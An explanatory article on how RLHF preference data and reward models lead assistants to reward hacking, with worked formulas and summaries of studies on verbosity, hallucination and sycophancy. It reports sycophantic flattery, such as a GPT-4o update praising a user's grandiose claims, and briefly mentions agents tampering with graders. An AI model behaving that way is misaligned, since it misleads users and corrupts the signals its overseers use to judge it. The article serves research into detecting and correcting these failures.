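# Reward Hacking Through Features That Predict Preference: Verbosity, Hallucination and Sycophancy

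## Preference labels, reward models and the policies trained on them

Developers train chat assistants partly on comparisons. A person or another language model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the assistant more likely to write the kind of answer that wins. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can choose between two. The picks record which answer won but not why, so a model can learn any property that winning answers tend to share, including ones the developer never meant to reward. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the model's score without raising the quality that the score is meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) includes needless length, flattery of the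 user and invented justifications among the forms of reward hacking.

Suppose a user asks what temperature water boils at in the mountains. One answer is "Water boils at 100 °C, in the mountains as anywhere else." The other is "Water boils at less than 100 °C in the mountains, because the air pressure is lower. At 3,000 metres it boils at about 90 °C." A labeller picks the longer answer. The prompt, the two answers and the label make up one preference pair, in which the longer answer is the chosen answer and the shorter one is the rejected answer.

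In this pair, the chosen answer is true and the rejected one is false, but the chosen answer is also more than twice as long, gives a reason and contains more figures. Any of these differences could explain the label. A developer who wants accuracy needs other pairs that separate it from the other properties, such as one in which the labeller picks a short true answer over a long false one. Such pairs will be scarce if true answers in the data are usually longer.

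### Who labels, and what they record

Paid contractors made the preference labels for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became standard. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 people through a screening test and gave them detailed written instructions. Each contractor ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, which yields six to 36 pairs. Two contractors agreed about 73% of the time, so on more than a quarter of comparisons the label depended on which contractor made it. The labels also depended on the instructions, because when criteria conflicted, contractors prioritized helpfulness to the user in the training labels but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

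Members of the public supply labels too. On Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing language models, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, declares a tie or marks both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, which keeps their reputations from influencing it, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, reported more than 240,000 votes in the site's first months. For each vote, the site logs the prompt, both answers, the models' names and the label, according to *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024). The record has no field for the visitor's reason. The site uses the votes for a public leaderboard, but they have the same form as training data.

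Increasingly, the labeller is a language model. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model reads two answers and a written principle, then picks the answer that better follows the principle. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, offers the rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Random errors tend to cancel over many thousands of pairs, but a consistent bias toward some feature does not. The bias in human labels is low only in relative terms, since Lambert also lists preferences for agreement, length and certain formatting among the biases to watch for when collecting preference data. Nobody outside the leading companies knows what mix of human and AI labels their current models are trained on.

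Much of a labeller's judgement is discarded before training, whoever the labeller is. Labellers often mark how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, and developers commonly reduce that mark to a binary label. The InstructGPT evaluations had a separate yes-or-no box for hallucination, but the formula used to train the reward model included only which of two answers ranked higher. A "chosen" answer is also not necessarily correct, because when both answers are wrong, the less bad one is still chosen.

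### From labels to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with a small added layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. Developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts the difference between two scores into the probability that one item beats the other:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

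Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected answer, $r$ the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer about boiling water 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1, the predicted probability of the human choice is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. If the order were right and the difference were 3, the probability would be 0.95 and the loss 0.05. Training therefore raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, most strongly for pairs that the reward model has in the wrong order.

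Only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt affect the predicted preferences. Adding the same amount to all of those scores changes no probability, so comparisons can determine a reward only up to such a shift, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*. A score of 1.5 has no meaning by itself. The loss also does not depend on where a difference comes from. A reward model that adds one point for being true and one that adds one point for being longer have exactly the same loss on the boiling-water pair. Which one a developer ends up with depends on the other pairs and on what is easiest to learn from them.

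High accuracy on fresh labels also does not show that a reward model has learned to judge quality rather than length. In a cross-validation experiment, the reward models that Ouyang and colleagues trained predicted the choices of labellers in the training group 72% of the time and those of labellers outside it 70% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another at close to the same rate, so this accuracy is about as high as one could hope for. But a model that relies partly on length can reach a similar figure wherever better answers also tend to be longer.

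### Three ways to use a learned preference

The original use is reinforcement learning. The language model in training, called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left alone, this process would chase the score wherever it led, including into odd text on which the reward model has never seen a label. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the policy $\pi_\theta$ maximises

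$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, also called the reference model. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how much more probable the policy makes its own answers than the starting model did: take the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and average it over answers that the policy writes. The KL coefficient β sets the price of that movement. A small β makes movement cheap and optimisation strong. Most RLHF implementations still used a penalty of this kind in 2026, according to Lambert.

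The objective has an exact solution, at least on paper:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Under the best policy, each answer's probability is its probability under the starting model multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. If the starting model was equally likely to write two answers and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1 and about 55 times as likely at β = 0.25. This factor depends only on the ratio of reward to β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward model's scores.

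Best-of-N leaves the policy's weights alone. The developer draws N answers to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest reward. It is simple enough that researchers often use it to test what a reward model favours before they pay for a training run. Selection also moves the output away from the starting model, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute the distance as

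$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For N = 16 this gives 1.8 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), and for N = 1,000 it gives 5.9. Because the distance grows with the logarithm of N, each further increase requires many more samples. Gao and colleagues needed 60,000 answers per prompt to reach about 10 nats. Developers can also make the selection permanent by fine-tuning the model on the winning answers, a method called rejection sampling.

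Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact solution above and turn it around, so that the reward appears as a function of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, but it depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a preference pair share a prompt, so the term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference. What remains is a loss that a developer can minimise directly on the preference pairs:

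$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

The quantity $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is DPO's implicit reward. An answer has a high implicit reward if training has made it more probable than it was at the start. If β = 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, the implicit rewards differ by only 0.14, and the predicted probability of the label is 0.53. Raising that prediction to 0.73, as in the earlier example, would require the odds between the two answers to shift by a factor of about 22,000. Modest changes to the probability of each word can add up to such a shift, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its words.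 DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling of new answers during training, but it offers no protection against a misleading pair, because it fits the same labels with the same formula.

### Features, reward hacking and the failures in question

A feature is a describable property of an answer. Lamparth and colleagues define it as a function that assigns a number to each prompt-answer pair, such as the answer's word count, or 1 if the answer contains a list and 0 if it does not. Researchers can pick features by hand or extract them with sparse autoencoders, small networks that convert a model's dense internal activations into a few active features that people can often name.

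An unintended feature is one that predicts the preference labels but is not the quality that the developer means to reward. Lamparth and colleagues use a narrower, statistical notion. They call a feature spurious if the expected true quality of the answer does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other features are fixed. For example, repeating the first sentence of the boiling-water answer would make it longer but no better. In real data, a longer answer often does contain more information, so they acknowledge that their definition may class length as relevant. Whether a feature is unintended depends on the developer's aims, so it cannot be determined from the labels alone.

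Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without raising the quality it was meant to measure. Wang and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which the reward rises while true quality falls, which would exclude padding that wastes the reader's time but does no other harm. The broader definition is more useful for studying unintended features, since much of what they produce is neutral in any single answer and becomes a nuisance only across many. Under either definition, exploiting a feature that labellers happened to favour differs from an agent rewriting the tests or tampering with the grader that checks its work, which Wang and colleagues class separately as exploitation of the environment.

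Verbosity is length beyond what the content of an answer needs. If a user asks for the capital of Australia and the assistant restates the question, gives the answer, describes the city's founding and closes with a summary, the response is verbose, even if every sentence is true.

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact, such as a sales figure in the summary of a report that contains no sales figures. Ouyang and colleagues measured hallucination on tasks of this type, where the answer should contain only what is in the source text and a labeller can check it by reading. Overconfidence is related, but it can only be seen across many answers. For example, a model is overconfident if it claims to be 90% sure of each of a hundred answers and gets 60 of them right.

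Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering users when their statements should be corrected or qualified. Lambert reproduces an example from OpenAI's GPT-4o after an update in April 2025. A user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, and the model praised them for "stepping into something very big". Since agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, a program can measure agreement by comparing the answer with the prompt, but measuring sycophancy also requires knowing whether the user was wrong.

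## How a reward model comes to reward an unintended feature

Training gives weight to any feature that helps to predict the labels, whatever the labellers' reasons were. A simplified reward model shows why. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$, where $\phi_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. For each preference pair, minimising the Bradley–Terry loss moves $w_i$ in proportion to

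$$(1-p)\,\big(\phi_i(x,y_c) - \phi_i(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the reward model currently assigns to the label, so pairs that it already predicts well have little effect. The second factor is the chosen answer's value for that feature minus the rejected answer's. The expression doesn't include the labeller's reason for choosing an answer, so if chosen answers are usually longer, the weight on length rises whether or not length was the reason. It stops rising when the decreases from pairs in which the shorter answer won balance the increases from pairs in which the longer one did.

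### A worked example with length and accuracy

Suppose that labellers care only about accuracy and always choose the more accurate of two answers. The more accurate answer is also the longer one in 80% of pairs. The reward model can measure length without error, but it is worse at checking facts: its own reading of which answer is more accurate matches the label in only 70% of pairs. Its errors are independent of length, so it misreads pairs equally often whether the longer or the shorter answer won. Out of 1,000 pairs, this gives:

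| | Longer answer chosen | Shorter answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reading matches the label | 560 | 140 |
| Accuracy reading contradicts the label | 240 | 60 |

In 620 of these pairs, the longer answer also seems more accurate to the model, and it wins 560 times and loses 60. In the other 380, the shorter answer seems more accurate, but the longer one still wins 240 times and loses 140. Let $w_L$ be the weight for being longer and $w_A$ the weight for seeming more accurate. The best fit reproduces both sets of odds:

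$$w_L + w_A = \ln\frac{560}{60} = 2.23, \qquad w_L - w_A = \ln\frac{240}{140} = 0.54$$

The solution is $w_L = \ln 4 = 1.39$ and $w_A = \ln(7/3) = 0.85$. Each weight is the logarithm of the odds that the feature, taken alone, points to the chosen answer. Those odds are 80 to 20 for length and 70 to 30 for the accuracy reading.

When the shorter answer seems more accurate, it still scores 0.54 below the longer one. The model gives the longer answer a 63% chance of being preferred in these pairs, compared with 90% when the longer answer also seems more accurate. Apparent accuracy therefore changes only the model's confidence, and the longer answer ranks first in all 1,000 pairs.

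An easily read feature can therefore get more weight than the intended one, even when no labeller cares about the easily read feature. Ordinary testing would not reveal the problem, because the model predicts 80% of labels correctly with an average loss of 0.45, while a model that used only the accuracy reading would predict 70% with a loss of 0.61. Training on more pairs of the same kind would not change the weights, because the proportions would stay the same. A more reliable reading of accuracy would help. At 95% reliability, its weight would be 2.94, about twice that of length.

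Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, ran an experiment much like this one. They used DPO to train three language models to pick the better of two products, with labels that depended only on how well each product met the user's request. Each product also carried the name of an invented source, and one name appeared on the better product in 80% of the 5,000 training pairs. When two products met the request equally well, the trained models picked the one from that source 70–75% of the time, compared with about half before training. When the name appeared on the better product in only half of the training pairs, the models developed no preference, and when it did so in 20% of them, the models avoided that source.

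### Four ways a feature comes to predict the label

Sometimes the feature accompanies real quality, as length does in the example. Explaining why water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains takes more words than giving a bare figure. The website a product comes from may be a similar feature. Song and colleagues tested 12 existing models and found that, between equally suitable items, the models favoured those from websites whose items tended to meet users' requirements well. When an item from a favoured site met one requirement fewer than an item from a disfavoured site, the models that picked just one of the two picked the worse item about two-thirds of the time. The tests do not show that preference training caused this favouritism, although the DPO experiment shows that it could have.

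Labellers may also like the feature itself. A visitor to Chatbot Arena might vote for an answer because its bullet points are easy to skim or because it takes their side. These tastes differ between groups of labellers. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test of the rule "prefer neutrality over information" on human labels. Where the rule applied, it matched 58% of the labels in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from 38 countries, but 41% in data from Chatbot Arena.

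A labeller who cannot check the intended quality has to judge by something else. For example, a labeller might have ten minutes to compare two summaries of a 90-page court judgment, one of which cites paragraph numbers. The citations make that summary look careful, whether or not the cited paragraphs support its claims. If labellers tend to pick such summaries, citations will predict the label even when they are invented, although every labeller wanted accuracy and thought they were choosing it.

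Finally, the chosen and rejected answers may come from different models. Every habit that distinguishes the two models then predicts the label, including habits that no labeller noticed. *More is Less* (2025) examines safety training in which the chosen answers came from an existing dataset and a model generated the rejected ones. The resulting models remained easy to attack with harmful requests. *More is Less* equalised the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, and separately kept only pairs with equal relevance scores. Neither change solved the problem, so length and relevance were not the only differences that identified the rejected answers. A single model can also produce such differences if a developer tells it to be helpful when writing the chosen answers and unhelpful when writing the rejected ones. *Icon²* (2025) adds that differences in sampling settings can have the same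 effect. Developers therefore often generate both answers with the same model, instructions and settings.

### Why the labels alone cannot separate these cases

Suppose a developer finds that labellers preferred the longer answer in 80% of pairs. Longer answers may be more accurate, labellers may like length itself or mistake detail for accuracy, or the better of the models that generated the answers may happen to be wordier. All four explanations can produce the same prompts, answers and labels. A reward model fitted to that data would be the same in each case, but the developer would want to keep the weight on length in some cases and remove it in others.

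Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it. The true reward is not identifiable from comparisons, partly because of the harmless shift in scores described earlier, but more seriously because features can vary together. If the longer answer were more accurate in every pair, and the model could measure accuracy perfectly, only the sum of the two weights would affect the loss, as with the single boiling-water pair. A reward model that relied on accuracy and one that relied on length would then differ only on answers that the dataset lacks, such as a long false one. To distinguish them, a developer needs evidence from outside the dataset, such as expert fact-checks or edited pairs in which only the length differs.

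Some of the missing information concerns the labellers themselves. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. It includes who the labeller was, which instructions they followed and what mistakes they tend to make. The authors prove that, with unlimited comparisons between uniformly drawn pairs, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count:

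$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers. An answer's Borda count is how often it beats the others on average, so the margin by which each labeller prefers it does not count. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that skipping it saves each of the 80% who are well off one unit of annoyance, while mentioning it is worth 20 units to each of the rest. Mentioning the grant is better on average, by 3.2 units per user, but it loses 80% of comparisons, and training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

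Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that any fixed procedure for learning from comparisons alone will sometimes rank answers differently from their average value to the people concerned, even with unlimited comparisons. The problem also arises in real datasets. Anthropic's HH-RLHF data combines labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, and the reward model's input doesn't show which is which. A reward model trained on both scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety training). Training on the harmlessness labels alone reduced this to 4%, but that model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

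Differences between labellers can also help reveal unintended influences on their judgements. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) treats each labeller's judgement as a weighted sum of hidden factors. It proves that one can recover the intended factors if every labeller uses all of them, no unintended factor influences every labeller, and the factors and weights vary enough. An unintended factor that influenced every labeller would look exactly like an intended one, so disagreements can expose a preference for length only if some labellers don't share it.

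### Causal confusion

Causal confusion means mistaking something that accompanies a cause for the cause itself. It is hard to measure in chat assistants because nobody can write down the true reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used simulated robots, for which they could write down a true reward. They generated preference labels from that reward, trained a reward model on 52,326 pairs, and then trained robots on the learned reward.

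A robot was trained to feed a patient with a spoon. Its reward model correctly predicted 97.6% of labels it had not seen in training, but the robot succeeded in only 60% of trials, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. In most of the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it further back almost always brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward moving the spoon back, and the robot pushed it past the mouth and behind the patient's head. A second robot, trained to reach for a target, learned to spin its arm instead because fast movement had been slightly more common in good examples. It succeeded in 10% of trials, although its reward model had correctly predicted 96.6% of unseen labels.

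Another experiment resembles the worked example more closely. The labels depended partly on whether the food stayed on the spoon, but the researchers removed the information about the food from the reward model's input. The robot then brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A robot with the same limited view but trained on the true reward still succeeded in 99% of trials, so the task remained possible. The reward model had put too much weight on what it could still observe, including joint movements unrelated to the goal.

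The failure rates are weak evidence about chat assistants, because Tien and colleagues trained small networks from scratch and, in the main experiments, used no penalty to keep the robots near a sensible starting policy. But a chat assistant's reward model can also predict nearly all new labels correctly and still have learned the wrong cause.

### A formal definition of a spurious feature

The definition of a spurious feature that Lamparth and colleagues use can be written as an equation. Let $R$ be the true quality of an answer, let $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ be the features under study, and let $\mu$ be the mix of prompts and answers on which a researcher examines them. Feature $\phi_i$ is spurious if its value adds nothing to a prediction of quality from the prompt and the other features:

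$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[R \mid x, \phi_1, \dots, \phi_K\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[R \mid x, (\phi_j)_{j \neq i}\big]$$

The definition requires that the feature can vary while the others stay fixed, because otherwise every feature would pass the test trivially. This is not always possible in text. For example, a five-word answer has little room for exclamation marks, so their number cannot vary freely while the length stays fixed.

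Whether a feature is spurious depends on which other features are on the list. In the worked example, quality means accuracy alone, so length is spurious if the list includes accuracy itself. But the reward model has only an estimate of accuracy that is right 70% of the time. If the list includes that estimate instead, length still carries information about quality, so it is no longer spurious and using it is statistically sensible.

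Lamparth and colleagues also interpret the definition causally, so that a spurious feature has no direct effect on quality and matters only through other features. They acknowledge that preference data cannot fully establish which features are spurious. The definition depends on $R$, which nobody observes, so the claim is precise but cannot be checked from labels.

### When labellers really do like the feature

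If people like longer or more agreeable answers, a reward model that learns this has arguably learned its data correctly, since it is trained to predict preferences. A developer who calls the result a bias may only be putting their own taste above that of the people they asked. Many such preferences are also reasonable. A list can be easier to use than a paragraph, and a worried user may want some reassurance along with the facts.

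The objection is right about the reward model, but it covers only one of the four cases. In the worked example nobody likes length, and the labeller with the court judgment would be dismayed to learn that the citations were invented. Even when labellers do like a feature, they like it only up to a point. Labels that favour 200 words over 100 do not show that anyone wants 2,000.

A claim of reward hacking therefore needs evidence other than the labels. Wang and colleagues define hacking relative to a true objective that is never observed directly, so anyone making the claim needs to state that objective and show separately that the answers fall short of it. The instructions to labellers can supply some of this evidence. If labellers were told to put truthfulness first but still chose pleasant falsehoods, a reward model that copies their choices works against the developer's stated aim. Other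 evidence can come from experts who check the facts, or from labellers who change their minds once they learn that an answer's extra paragraphs repeat the first. But if the developer only wanted to win visitors' votes, an assistant that adds lists because visitors like them is doing what the developer wanted.

Reward models can also favor a feature more strongly than people do. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) scored answers from many language models with five popular reward models, then compared each language model's average score with its rating from human votes on Chatbot Arena. The two generally rose together, but some language models scored far higher than their votes justified. One of them, a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, sometimes outscored models that people rated much more highly. Four of the five reward models overrated it by a wide margin, though the human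 votes came from different prompts, which could explain part of the gap. The overvalued models had all gone through preference training, so they may have already picked up the features that reward models tend to overvalue.

### Memorised traces of how a dataset was built

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for features that reward models pick up from the way a dataset is constructed. For each of two datasets, they trained the same reward model on 25 overlapping subsets, so that each preference pair was included 20 times and left out five times. They measured how far the reward model had memorised a pair by comparing the average probability it gave the correct label when the pair was included with the average when it was left out. They then tested which of 84 features, along with records about the labellers and the models, predicted this difference.

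In PRISM, where the answers came from 21 language models, one of the strongest predictors of which answer people preferred was which models had written the two answers. The reward model was not given the models' names, but it could recognise their styles. It learned to favour the styles of models that people usually preferred, and it memorised the exceptions in its training data. When people preferred a less popular model's answer, the reward model did moderately worse than usual on pairs it had seen in training and much worse on new pairs.

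In the other dataset, Community Alignment, a single model had written all the answers, so the reward model could not use that clue. It memorised traces of recruitment instead. Its predictions were much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and the others in English proficiency or choice of topics.

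In both datasets, the reward model tended to favour the longer or more complex answer on pairs it had not seen. When the shorter or simpler answer was the preferred one, it often chose correctly only after training on that pair. Its accuracy on the training data therefore understated how much it would rely on length when scoring new answers.

Verhoeven and colleagues did not edit answers to test for causes, so these results show only associations. They also trained the reward models for three passes through the data, which would encourage memorisation, although performance on fresh data was best after one. The reward models had only 1 billion parameters, but a partial repeat with 3 billion led to the same conclusions. A test set drawn from the same dataset contains answers in the same models' styles and labels from the same waves of recruits, so reliance on these shortcuts can look like good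 judgement. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest testing reward models on answers from models, or labels from groups of people, that were absent from training.

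## How optimisation amplifies a small error in the reward

A reward model that only slightly favours an unintended feature can produce a policy that shows the feature in most of its answers. The cause is the exponential in the earlier formula for the best policy, written here with the term $Z(x)$ in full:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

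Here $e^{r/\beta}$ is an answer's weight, and $Z(x)$ is the average weight.

Suppose a user makes a false claim, and the starting model endorses it in 30% of its answers and corrects it in the rest. Every endorsement scores 0.5 more than every correction, and the scores do not differ in any other way. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap corresponds to labellers who pick the endorsement 62% of the time. Training multiplies the odds of endorsement, which start at 3 to 7, by $e^{0.5/\beta}$:

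| β | 1/β | Odds multiplied by | Rate of endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 12.2 | 84% |

The reward model is the same in every row, and only the strength of optimisation changes. At β = 0.1, the policy's rate would be 98%, even though the labellers' preference was only mild.

This also holds when scores vary within each group, provided they vary in the same way around both averages, because the variation then multiplies both groups' weights by the same factor, which cancels. The starting rate matters more. If the starting model endorsed the claim only 1% of the time, the rate at β = 0.2 would be 11%.

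### What decides the direction

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases agreement with false claims in general. (They write β for what is 1/β here.) Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false claim and 0 if it corrects it. The average of $A$ under the trained policy is $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[A\,e^{r/\beta}]/Z(x)$. Subtracting the average under the starting model gives their first theorem:

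$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(A,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

Agreement becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with the weight among the starting model's answers. The theorem holds for any bounded feature, so $A$ could also stand for the presence of a list or an invented citation.

For a feature that is either present or absent, the covariance equals $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)$, where $p$ is the starting model's rate of agreement, $m_1$ is the average weight of its agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is the average weight of its correcting ones. In the worked example at β = 0.2, if corrections score 0, the agreement rate rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × (12.2 − 1) / 4.35 = 0.54, from 30% to 84%. If the starting model almost always corrects the claim, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero, which gives the model some protection.

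Under weak optimisation, the condition becomes simpler. When β is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the change in the rate is approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the mean reward gap: the average score of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting ones. Agreement rises if the gap is positive. In the worked example at β = 1, this approximation gives a rate of 40.5%, compared with an exact value of 41.4%.

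Under stronger optimisation, the mean gap can predict the wrong direction of change, because a few very high scores can dominate an average of exponentials. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5% score 3. The mean gap favours correction by 0.85. Starting from 30%, agreement falls to 24% at β = 1, as the gap predicts, but rises to 55% at β = 0.5 because the policy shifts toward the rare agreeing answers that score 3. Shapira and colleagues give the opposite case, in which a few high-scoring corrections eventually reverse a rise in agreement. A developer who checks only a reward model's average scores would miss both reversals.

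### The same effect in best-of-N

Best-of-N needs no idealised training, so its formula is exact apart from ties. Let $U(y)$ be the fraction of the starting model's answers that score no higher than $y$. An answer wins if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which happens with probability $U^{N-1}$. The change in agreement is therefore

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(A,\, U^{N-1}\big)$$

With N = 16, selection makes an answer at the 99th percentile about 14 times as likely as before and one at the 90th percentile about three times as likely, but it almost never picks an answer at the median.

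The winner depends only on how the scores rank, not on their size. In the worked example, the winner endorses the false claim whenever at least one of the N answers does, which happens 76% of the time with four answers and 94% with eight. These rates would be the same if endorsements scored only 0.001 more than corrections. Real scores also vary among endorsements and among corrections, which weakens the effect, but a tiny bias can still matter when little else separates the candidates.

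### From labellers' choices to the reward gap

A positive reward gap has to come from the labels. Only mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them, compare the two groups directly. Shapira and colleagues summarise the labellers' choices on these pairs with a single number:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_0}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

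Here $y_1$ is an agreeing answer and $y_0$ a correcting one, both drawn from the starting model, and $P$ is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$. $B$ is the average log-odds in favour of agreement. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the labellers exactly, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, each score difference equals the log-odds for that pair. The average difference, Δ, therefore equals $B$.

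It might seem that the gap must be positive if labellers prefer the agreeing answer in most mixed pairs. But log-odds measure how lopsided each preference is, so a few heavy defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose that labellers pick nine in ten of the agreeing answers over a correction 60% of the time. The remaining one in ten agree so crudely that labellers pick them only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of mixed pairs overall, but

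$$B = 0.9 \times \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} + 0.1 \times \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} = -0.09$$

The mean gap is negative, so very weak optimisation makes agreement slightly less common. But further optimisation soon removes the crude answers, and the polite agreeing ones still score higher than corrections. With a starting rate of 30%, agreement in this example would already reach 37% at β = 1.

Real labellers do not follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and Shapira and colleagues give a four-answer example in which $B$ is positive but the fitted reward has a negative gap. They also prove a bound for such cases. If all the preference probabilities on mixed pairs, true and predicted, lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, and the reward model's predictions are off by $\varepsilon$ on average, then

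$$\Delta \;\geq\; B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

With probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and an average error of two percentage points, a value of $B$ above 0.22 guarantees a positive gap.

The bias favours whatever the user believes, so $B$ can be positive both for a prompt that claims a policy failed and for one that claims it succeeded. Balancing a dataset between opposing views therefore does not remove the bias. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because that person may believe the misconception in the prompt. They did not test this, but if they are right, the stronger bias would affect sites such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors judge the answers to their own prompts.

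### A penalty on agreement

Developers could try to correct the reward instead of the labels. Shapira and colleagues look for a policy that agrees with false claims no more often than the starting model did but otherwise stays as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary training would produce. They prove that exactly one policy meets this description, and that a developer can reach it by running the same training with a corrected reward:

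$$r_{\mathrm{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda(x)\,A(x,y), \qquad \lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the first worked example, a penalty of 0.5 cancels the gap at every β and returns the rate of endorsement to 30%. In the example with rare high scores, the penalty is zero at β = 1 and 0.53 at β = 0.5, so a developer who changes the strength of optimisation may have to recalculate the penalty. The penalty lowers the reward of every agreeing answer to a prompt by the same amount, so the relative probabilities within each group, agreeing answers and corrections, don't change.

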